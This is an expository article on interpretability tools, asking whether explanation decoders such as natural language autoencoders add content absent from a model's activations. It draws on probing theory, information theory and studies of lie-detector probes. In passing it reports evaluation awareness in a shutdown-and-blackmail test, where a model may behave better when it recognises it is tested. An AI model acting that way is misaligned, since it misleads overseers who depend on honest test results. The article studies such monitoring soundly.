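# Can interpretability tools that generate explanations add information that is not in a model's activations?

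## Activations and the tools that read them

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a trained model. A language model such as Claude or Llama turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them from one stage to the next, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability tools turn some of these intermediate numbers into something a person can use. Many apply a set formula and return a score. Since about 2024, researchers have also used a second language model to describe the numbers in sentences, and that model has its own knowledge and tendencies. A reader who finds something surprising in the description needs to know which model it came from.

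### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers called an embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 of them, and the small Llama 3 model common in interpretability experiments has 32. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an update of the same length and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

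$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is what the previous layer left behind and $h'_\ell$ is the total after attention has made its addition. An activation, in the sense used here, is the list $h_\ell$ at one layer and one position. After the last layer the model multiplies the list by a final table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score (a logit). The next token comes from those scores.

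The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers. The paper treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that layers use to pass information to one another. It is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands wide in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

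Attention moves information between positions, so the activation at one word also holds information about the words before it. A tool that reads a single activation may therefore recover a good deal about the whole passage. The individual numbers in an activation mean little by themselves, so nobody can pick out one number that stands for "Paris". Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. Neurons also have to share dimensions, since one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

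Researchers read activations because a model can represent things that it does not write. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". A description generated from its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests a tool on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The tool named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

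Of the things a model may leave unsaid, safety testers are most interested in evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, which makes the result hard to rely on. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and also learns something it could use to blackmail him. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports that descriptions of the activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" in a run where the model voiced no such suspicion. The describing model wrote that sentence, and it can't be checked against what the tested model really believed because no one can observe that belief.

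### Two families of tools

Fixed readouts apply a set formula to an activation and return scores. The simplest is the linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results; a researcher fits the weights beforehand to labelled examples. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix from the end of the model to an earlier layer, which gives a score for each token the model might output if computation stopped there. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary and returns the strength of each entry. Training produces the dictionary without names for its entries. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a person or another model adds the names later, after looking at the texts in which an entry is strongest.

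Explanation decoders are language models that take an activation as input, roughly where a word would normally go, and write text about it. One early method, Patchscopes, uses an existing model with no further training. Activation oracles are trained on many kinds of questions about activations, and a user can ask them anything, such as whether a passage is formal in tone. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes no question. Its verbalizer writes four or five short snippets about the activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, uses the snippets to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

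The two families of tools produce different kinds of output, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has just read *Le café de la rue Mouffetard ouvre à six heures*, and its activations at the last word are only four numbers, (1.2, −0.4, 0.7, 2.0). A probe for "French" has the weights (1.0, 0.5, −0.3, 0.9). Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.21 + 1.8 = 2.59. The logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, turns this into 0.93. Given the same four numbers, a decoder writes: "The text describes a café in Paris that opens early in the morning. It comes from a travel guide to the Latin Quarter."

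The probe gives only a score for French. That score may be wrong, or may respond to accented letters rather than to French itself, but it makes no claim about travel guides. The decoder's explanation contains several claims, and the text does not support them equally. The café and the early hour are in the text. Paris is not, although rue Mouffetard is a real street there. Perhaps the target model linked the street to its city and added something like "Paris" to its activation, which the decoder then read. Or perhaps the activation held only the street name, and the decoder, which also learned about Paris in training, filled in the city. The decoder would produce the same sentence in either case. The travel guide could be a guess by the target model, a guess by the decoder, or embellishment.

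### The worry about invented content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced NLAs in May 2026, raise this problem about their own method. It is not possible to tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to a given explanation, they write, and the verbalizer "could in principle perform inference beyond what the activation encodes". By contrast they describe sparse autoencoders and probes as simple linear operations, which "presumably have less capacity to hallucinate". Spelled out and hardened a little, the thought becomes an argument:

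1. Probes and sparse autoencoders are simple operations.
2. A simple operation cannot report anything that its input does not contain.
3. Explanation decoders are not simple operations.

This argument implies that a decoder's sentence can contain invented information but a fixed readout's score cannot. The NLA paper makes a weaker claim, that fixed readouts "presumably" have "less capacity" for invention, which allows that they may have some. It is easy to mistake this for the stronger claim, though, and each step of the argument for that claim needs testing.

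A linear probe's arithmetic is simple. The whole procedure is less clearly so, since someone chose the label "French", collected the examples and fitted the weights, and the score can't be interpreted without knowing those choices. The claim that simple operations cannot invent things is more doubtful. Although a probe cannot make up a travel guide, it can return a confident score for the wrong reason. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that actually responds to how common a word is. They add that a sufficiently expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the activations contain no information about the property. The protection that simplicity offers therefore presumably depends on how simple the probe is.

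Decoders are complex (an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the entire target model), and the worry that this complexity leads to invented claims in practice is well founded. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split the explanations from four publicly released NLAs into separate claims and check each one against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. That range overstates the problem in one respect, because the check used the text and not the activation, so a correct report of a plan the model had formed but not yet written down would also count as unsupported. But such reports would have to be very common to account for three quarters of all claims, and some of the failures are clear errors, such as wrong names for a person whose name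 the text gives.

Why decoders add unsupported detail is less settled than the fact that they do. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), for example, lists the decoder's expectations as a language model as only one possible source, alongside limited training data and a poor fit between the activation and the decoder. A decoder can misread information in the activation as well as add information that isn't there.

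Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less prone to making new inferences than a model asked afterwards whether it suspected a test, because the verbalizer receives only one activation while the model can go back over the entire conversation. A verbalizer may have more room to add information than a probe, but less than a model with the full text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that activations may store some information in forms that linear tools cannot detect. If so, the simplicity that keeps a probe from adding information also makes it miss some, and a low probe score is weak evidence that the information is absent.

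### "Deterministic" and "generative"

Calling fixed readouts deterministic and explanation decoders generative conflates three differences between the tools: whether they sample their output at random, how rich their output vocabulary is, and how much information they already contain. The label "generative" therefore doesn't identify which of these differences create the risk that a tool will invent information.

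Sampling is the least important of these for the present question. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and it can draw one at random or always take the most likely. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. NLA verbalizers draw at temperature 1, so the same activation yields somewhat different text each time. Without sampling, the decoder in the example above would be deterministic, but it could still write about a travel guide to the Latin Quarter on every run. Switching sampling off can also hide a sign of low confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) covers four oracles that answered correctly on between 17% and 65% of samples. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure of confidence was agreement across twenty sampled answers, which a single fixed answer can't provide. Karvonen and colleagues warn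 that their oracles will often answer even when confidence is low.

The vocabulary of a tool limits what it can discover and what it can get wrong. A probe can detect only the property it was built for. The logit lens is limited to single tokens and a sparse autoencoder to the features in its dictionary, but an NLA can use ordinary English. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, NLA explanations kept describing the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began, which led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data. A probe would have helped only if someone had already thought to build one for the user's native language. Ordinary English also lets an NLA produce false quotations. One explanation of the rabbit couplet attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it.

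The worry about inference is a worry about prior knowledge. A decoder can draw on whatever a language model learns from its training text, including where rue Mouffetard is, whereas the French probe has only four weights. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that a verbalizer with knowledge the target model lacks is "too expressive" and fabricates answers from that knowledge. Their results show that this problem has little to do with repeatability. Changing only how the computer scheduled the runs moved the average accuracy of Patchscopes from 0.38 to 0.49. Li and colleagues judged trained verbalizers far more deterministic, but found that they also answered from their own knowledge.

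| Tool | Random sampling | What it can return | What it brings with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | No | A score for a chosen label | Weights fitted to labelled examples |
| Logit lens | No | A score for each token | The target model's unembedding matrix |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | Strengths of dictionary entries | A learned dictionary, with names added later |
| Activation oracle, read as a score | No | A preference between two words | A whole language model |
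| NLA verbalizer, sampling off | No | English text | A whole language model |
| NLA verbalizer, as normally used | Yes | English text | A whole language model |

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an activation oracle to produce a score. The researchers gave the oracle an activation and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. One version of the question forced the next word to be one of those two. Instead of sampling an answer, they took the difference between the oracle's logits for the two words. They repeated the question with the words in the opposite order, in case the oracle was biased towards whichever came last. The result is a single number, much like a probe's 0.93, but a language model computed it after reading a question that already mentioned evaluation.

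## What it means for information to be in an activation

In the café example, the decoder writes "Paris", a word missing from the text, which raises the question of whether "Paris" was in the activation. Information theory gives an exact answer, which implies that no tool of either family can add anything to what the activation contains. This answer is correct, but it only partly settles the question, because many things that the target model never computed also count as present under the theory.

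### Why no tool can add information about the input

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a text names one of four people, all equally likely, someone who has not seen the text needs two yes-or-no questions to find out which, so the uncertainty (the entropy) is 2 bits. For any variable $X$ with probabilities $p(x)$ it is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Textbooks write entropy as $H$, a letter that stands for the activation here. The mutual information between $X$ and another variable $Y$ is the average amount by which learning $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$:

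$$I(X;Y) = \mathrm{Ent}(X) - \mathrm{Ent}(X \mid Y)$$

It is zero when the two variables are unrelated.

Now let $X$ be the text, $H$ the activation that the target model computes from it, and $Z$ the explanation. The decoder produces $Z$ from $H$, its own weights and, if it samples, some random numbers. Suppose that neither the weights nor the random numbers depend on which text came up. Then the data processing inequality applies:

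$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;H)$$

The proof uses the fact that the information $H$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $X$ equals both $I(X;H) + I(X;Z \mid H)$ and $I(X;Z) + I(X;H \mid Z)$. Given $H$, the explanation depends only on the decoder's weights and chance, which are independent of the text, so $I(X;Z \mid H)$ is zero. Since $I(X;H \mid Z)$ cannot be negative, $I(X;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(X;H)$. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality to successive stages of a single model, where information about the right answer cannot increase from the input to the internal state, or from the internal state to the sampled output.

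The proof does not depend on the decoder's size, so the limit on information about the input applies equally to a probe with four weights and a language model with billions.

The condition can easily fail, for example when the question reveals something about the text. An auditor who has read a transcript and asks an oracle "Does the model suspect that the blackmail scenario is staged?" has told the oracle about blackmail. The explanation then depends on the question $Q$ as well as on $H$, and the limit rises to $I(X;H,Q)$, some of which may come from $Q$ alone. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* avoids this problem by asking the same question about every text, so the wording cannot explain why the oracle scores one transcript higher than another.

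The other way to add information is to select among explanations. Suppose the activation holds nothing about which of four people the text names, so the decoder guesses at random. If an auditor who knows the answer draws twenty explanations and keeps the best, the right name turns up at least once with probability $1-(3/4)^{20}$, or 99.7%. The explanation the auditor quotes therefore carries nearly 2 bits about the text, all of them from the auditor. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026), a paper on auditing a benchmark for drones, excludes such cases by definition. It requires that a readout take only the representation as input, because if outside observations could fill the gaps, the readout's success could not be attributed to the representation alone.

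### Four people and their countries

Suppose the condition does hold. A text names one of four invented people, Varn, Reck, Lund or Quill, and the activation encodes which one, so $I(X;H)$ is 2 bits. In training, the decoder memorized that they come from Norway, Peru, Kenya and Japan, respectively. The target model was never given these pairings. When the decoder is given the activation for Reck, it writes "This person comes from Peru."

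Anyone with the list can work back from Peru to Reck, so $Z$ carries the full 2 bits about $X$ and the inequality holds. But the target model may not have learned anything about where Reck comes from. The decoder has added content to the sentence, but no information as the theory defines it.

The number of bits $Z$ carries does not depend on whether the sentences are true. If the decoder had memorized the countries in the wrong order, every sentence would be false, but $Z$ would still carry 2 bits. $Z$ would carry only 1.5 bits if Varn and Reck both came from Norway, even though every sentence could be true.

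In this sense, the activation does contain the country. Mutual information depends on the joint probabilities of two variables, and the joint probabilities of names and countries already include the list. A reader who knows those probabilities and sees $H$ can identify the country with certainty. But the auditor wanted to learn about a different variable, $K$, which is whether the target model has learned where the person comes from. The decoder writes the same sentence either way, so $I(K;Z)$ is zero. The sentence carries 2 bits about a text that the auditor could have read anyway and no information about the model.

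Li and colleagues illustrate the same ambiguity with a person called Alice. A later section describes experiments with invented people that can show which model supplied the country.

Real explanations can carry information about a text even when many of their claims are unsupported or wrong. Lek and colleagues gave a reader model only an NLA's explanation and asked it to pick the source text's true continuation from ten candidates. With the four released NLAs, the reader chose correctly between 96.6% and 99.0% of the time, although unsupported or contradicted claims made up more than half of the explanations. One source text gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but two of the surnames end much as Grizzell does, and a reader could probably use that to choose between candidate texts.

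### Recoverable in principle

Someone who says that an activation contains a piece of information could mean four different things:

- a perfect reader could recover it;
- some particular, limited reader could recover it;
- the target model represents it, as that content;
- the target model uses it in producing its output.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed that a probe estimates the mutual information $I(T;R)$ between a property $T$ and a representation $R$, which is how much a perfect reader could learn about $T$ from $R$. Researchers at the time were training probes to predict grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and many held that probes should be simple. Any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, equal to the entropy of $T$ minus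 the probe's average surprisal at the correct label. Better probes give tighter bounds, so Pimentel and colleagues argued for using the most accurate probe available, however complex. In terms of mutual information, there is also no difference between a probe finding a property in the representation and merely learning the task, a distinction that had worried researchers.

They then assumed that no two sentences produce the same representation. In that case BERT has an inverse, and for a sentence $S$

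$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

Both inequalities are instances of the data processing inequality. Since the two ends are equal, the middle term must equal them. BERT's representations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and the same proof works for any other property. Even without the assumption, the first inequality shows that the representations can never contain more information than the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

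Their assumption has since gained support for decoder-only models, such as GPT and Llama. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely give such a model different activations at the last token. The proof relies on how smoothly the activations vary with the model's weights. Because of this smoothness, two given prompts produce the same activation (a collision) either at every possible setting of the weights or only on a set of settings with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a setting that gives the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore avoid collisions with probability one, and they show that ordinary training does not create any. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models.

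The proof treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that actual activations have finite precision. An activation of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. There are more 10,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must produce the same activation, though nobody may ever find such a pair. Even when only one prompt produces a given activation, that prompt can be hard to find, a problem *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) addresses. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm needs the activations at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last position's activation alone to future work.

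If nearly everything about the text can in principle be recovered from an activation, saying that a particular fact is recoverable tells us very little. In this sense, an activation computed from the product of two large primes contains the primes. If a test transcript differs in any way from ordinary use, the activation contains the fact that it is a test, whether or not the model detected this. This sense also rules out privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. The text and the target model's weights determine the activation, so someone with both and unlimited computing power would learn nothing from seeing it.

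### Recoverable by a limited reader

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the theorem but rejected the idea that probes are for estimating mutual information. If we represent each sentence by its own unique whole number, that number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation, but it is far less useful. Likewise, an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the plain version, provided the reader can do the enormous computation needed to break the cipher. BERT contributes this kind of computation, which makes a property easier to extract than it was from the raw text.

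Pimentel and colleagues had already accepted that BERT may make syntax easier to extract. They urged others to define ease of extraction but did not attempt it themselves. Their own measurements showed why a definition was needed. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. In theory, BERT carries at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText. But their estimate for BERT was lower in several of the eleven languages, by 4.2% of the total in Turkish, because the probes had limited data to learn from.

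A definition already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. Each rule $f$ takes an observation $x$, or no observation ($\varnothing$), and returns probabilities for the values of $Y$. The set must also allow the reader to ignore the observation. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the set can reach:

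$$\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the drop in uncertainty that the observation brings:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, computation can increase it.

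In a toy example, an activation holds two numbers, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and $Y$ is whether they match. A perfect decoder can recover the full 1 bit of information about $Y$. A linear probe recovers none of it, because its weighted sums are spread evenly around zero for both matches and mismatches, whatever weights it uses, so it does best by ignoring the numbers. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers and stores the product, a linear probe on that layer can recover the whole bit. Xu and colleagues describe such gains as violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully describes the processing as making existing information more usable without creating any, so the inequality still holds for mutual information.

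An explanation decoder is also a limited reader, though its $\mathcal{V}$ is very large. In the toy case, it could multiply the two numbers itself and correctly report a match, and its report would look the same whether or not the target model had compared them. So when a decoder finds something that a linear probe misses, it may have read a result that the target model stored in a complicated form, or it may have computed the result itself. Information may also be present in an activation even if the decoder doesn't report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

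Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised the framework in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They call the 2020 conclusion "rather unintuitive" and trace it to the assumption that the reader knows the true probabilities. Their reader has prior beliefs and limited data, and evidence can make the reader's predictions worse. In one of their examples, two variables are unrelated but the reader expects them to match. If each has four possible values, seeing one makes the reader about 0.07 bits worse at predicting the other. A decoder that has learned in training to expect a certain kind of text could go wrong in the same way.

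Auditors usually have the text already, and want to know what the activation adds to it. Hewitt and colleagues extended usable information to cover this. With $B$ for what the reader already has,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to Y \mid B) = \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, H)$$

To estimate it, they train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the activation, then subtract the first result from the second. They tried this on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, using each word's context-free embedding as the baseline. The usual comparison had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but the new one showed that only the part already available from the embedding fades. If the baseline is instead the whole prompt and the reader is a capable language model, a positive result would mean that the activation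 gives the reader information it could not extract from the prompt alone. In this sense, an activation can hold "privileged information" for that reader, though not for a perfect one.

### Represented and used by the target model

How much usable information an activation contains depends on what extracts it, which in these definitions is the auditor's tool. That information may not represent anything for the target model. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age even if no system treats them as representing age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example and describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between such natural information and representation, in which a state has content that matters to how a system works.

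*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in that behavior. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about which ink the printer had in stock. A traveler choosing a route uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets but not the ink. In roughly the same way, the activation for Reck carries information about Peru without representing it.

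Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also requires information and use, and adds that the state must be able to misrepresent. Yetman omits this condition, arguing that accuracy alone does not explain success. For example, a map that is right only about the highways is good enough for a driver who stays on them. Harding's condition seems worth keeping for evaluation awareness, because a model can mistake an ordinary user for a tester. Mutual information cannot express that mistake, because a state that responds to both users and testers just carries less information about which is which.

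Šekrst and Geld point out that a state can also track testing closely while representing something else, such as how artificial a prompt is or the formatting typical of benchmarks. They compare two ways of identifying Texas when a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" describes how the model reached Texas, while "the Lone Star State" identifies the same place without describing the process. Similarly, "comes from Peru" identifies Reck through a fact that the target model may not use.

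Under Su and Zhang's causal definition, a classifier uses a variable if setting that variable to different values changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. They prove with a small example that information can be perfectly readable from a representation even if the classifier doesn't use it. The representation consists of two unrelated numbers, and the classifier's output depends only on the sign of the second. A readout can recover the first number exactly, but changing that number never affects the output.

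Trained networks can also contain information that probes can read but that doesn't affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping in activations from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a parallel from human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize it.

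Both philosophical accounts include some use in their definition of representation, but a model can still represent something without using it to produce a particular output. For example, a model might represent that it is being tested and act on this in some conversations, even though the reply an auditor is examining would have been the same without that representation. Later sections cover the experiments that test for this.

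### What an auditor needs to show

Different claims about a model call for different senses of "in".

| Claim | What must be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| These stored activations reveal nothing about the user's text | Not even a perfect reader could recover it | Rarely possible, since activations almost always identify the text |
| This monitor can pick out test-like prompts | The information is usable by that monitor | Accuracy on new prompts |
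| The model recognizes that this is a test | The model represents the situation as a test | A state that follows testing rather than its usual signs, and guides related behavior |
| The model behaved well because it recognized the test | The model used that representation in this output | Behavior that changes when the state changes |

The truth of an explanation is weak evidence for the last two claims, because the decoder can supply a true sentence itself. For example, "This person comes from Peru" is true of Reck, but that information did not come from the target model. If the target model wrongly represents Reck as Chilean, a faithful decoder will write "Chile", which is false about Reck but accurately reports what the model represents. A benchmark that scores explanations against the facts would therefore reward the decoder that supplied the fact itself and penalize the one that read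 the activation.

Explanations about evaluation awareness can easily be correct without being informative, because the transcripts studied usually do come from tests. A decoder that wrote "this is a test" about every activation would usually be right, but its explanations would carry zero bits of information about the activations. Such an explanation is evidence about the target model only if it varies with how the model represents its situation. Comparing different texts cannot isolate this, since the decoder could be responding to the texts themselves. Giving the same model the same text produces the same activation, so a cleaner comparison needs either a second target model that has different knowledge and reads the same text, or a direct change to the activation.

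## How probes and other fixed readouts bring in outside content

Outside content can enter even before a probe runs, when a researcher chooses the labels, the texts, the layer and a name for the result. The case for trusting fixed readouts is that they compute something simple, but that simplicity doesn't rule out content from these choices.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for French. They collect 500 French texts, labelled 1, and 500 texts in other languages, labelled 0. The target model reads each text, and the researcher saves the activation $h$ at one layer and one position, often the last token. Logistic regression then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

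$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

close to 1 for the French texts and close to 0 for the others. To do this it minimizes

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of text $i$. The sum penalizes confident wrong answers. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters because an activation may have thousands of numbers and the researcher only a few hundred texts. The target model itself does not change.

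A cruder method, which needs no optimization, is to average the activations on French text, average those on other text, and use the difference between the two averages as the probe's weights. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, sets the threshold halfway between the projected averages. It describes this kind of probe as having no learned weights, although the labels still determine which activations go into each average.

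Researchers then test the probe on texts that were not used to fit it. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, one that does no better than chance has 0.5, and one that ranks every pair backwards has 0. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, removed exact duplicates and kept examples built from the same template on the same side of the split between fitting and test texts. Otherwise, a probe can do well on the test by detecting templates that were in the fitting texts.

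In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, can find features in a language model because parts of the model itself read the residual stream through linear maps. They argue that any feature such a map can read must lie in the same directions whatever the context. When they gave a small model a nonlinear output stage in place of a linear one, it answered about 95% of arithmetic problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20% right.

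### Labels that a probe can memorize

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's success at predicting parts of speech shows that the model encodes them, or only that the probe has learned the task from its labels. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. ELMo, the early language model they probed, could not have learned these assignments, because the researchers invented them. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

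| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe memorized less than the larger one, but it still got 71.2% of the random tags right. None of those pairings of word and tag came from ELMo. Shrinking the probes reduced memorization and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably reduce memorization.

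The same thing can happen with the four invented people. A researcher labels texts about Varn, Reck, Lund and Quill with Norway, Peru, Kenya and Japan, then fits a linear probe with one output per country. The activation encodes which person the text names, so the probe can learn to return "Peru" for Reck. It will also be right about new texts on the same four people, so it will do well on an ordinary held-out test. But the probe learned the pairings from the researcher's labels, and the target model never learned them. This can also work with many more people. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,096 weights and a constant for each country, which is enough to fit any assignment of countries to 4,097 people whose activations are in general position.

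The probe fails when a text names a fifth person, Tamm. It has no entry for Tamm, so it returns whichever country scores highest, which over many such people will be right about one time in four. If the target model had learned where people come from and stored countries in consistent directions, a probe fitted to some people should work on others. The researcher should therefore hold out some people, as well as some texts, when fitting the probe. Hewitt and Liang describe a similar limit for their control task, where a probe can do no better than chance on words it did not see in training.

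Pimentel and colleagues criticize selectivity because a lookup table with no learned weights would do very well on the control task, by returning the tag it saw in training and guessing the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy depends on the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's own results support that doubt. The linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags at ELMo's first layer but only about 65% at the second, probably because each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity thus depends on both the probe and the representation, and high selectivity doesn't prove that a probe is reading the right thing. It is still useful as a warning, because when selectivity is low, we learn little about the target model from high accuracy. Barez and colleagues still recommend it in 2026.

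### The name on the direction

A probe can work on new texts, and even on new people, and still respond to something other than the property it is named after. Groups of labelled texts usually differ in several ways, and the fitting procedure uses whichever differences separate the groups. The researcher then names the probe after the difference they had in mind.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. They collected 8,916 answers to factual questions from three models. Half the answers came from the ordinary assistant and were true. The rest came from the same models playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and were false. On Llama 3.3 70B most of the probes separated the two groups well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

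In this test, every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character and every true answer followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both true and false answers after the character prompt. The score of a probe trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The score of another, which reads the model's activation while the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Two other probes' scores barely changed (0.899 to 0.885, and 0.906 to 0.901), so not all of the original scores came from detecting the prompt.

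To find out what the failing probes were responding to, the researchers built datasets in which a suspected cue favored the wrong answer. One dataset includes a prompt asking for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39 on this dataset. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so these probes tended to rank wrong answers that followed the instruction as more truthful than correct answers that broke it. The exception scored 0.956 here but had the opposite problem on the original character answers, where it scored 0.196.

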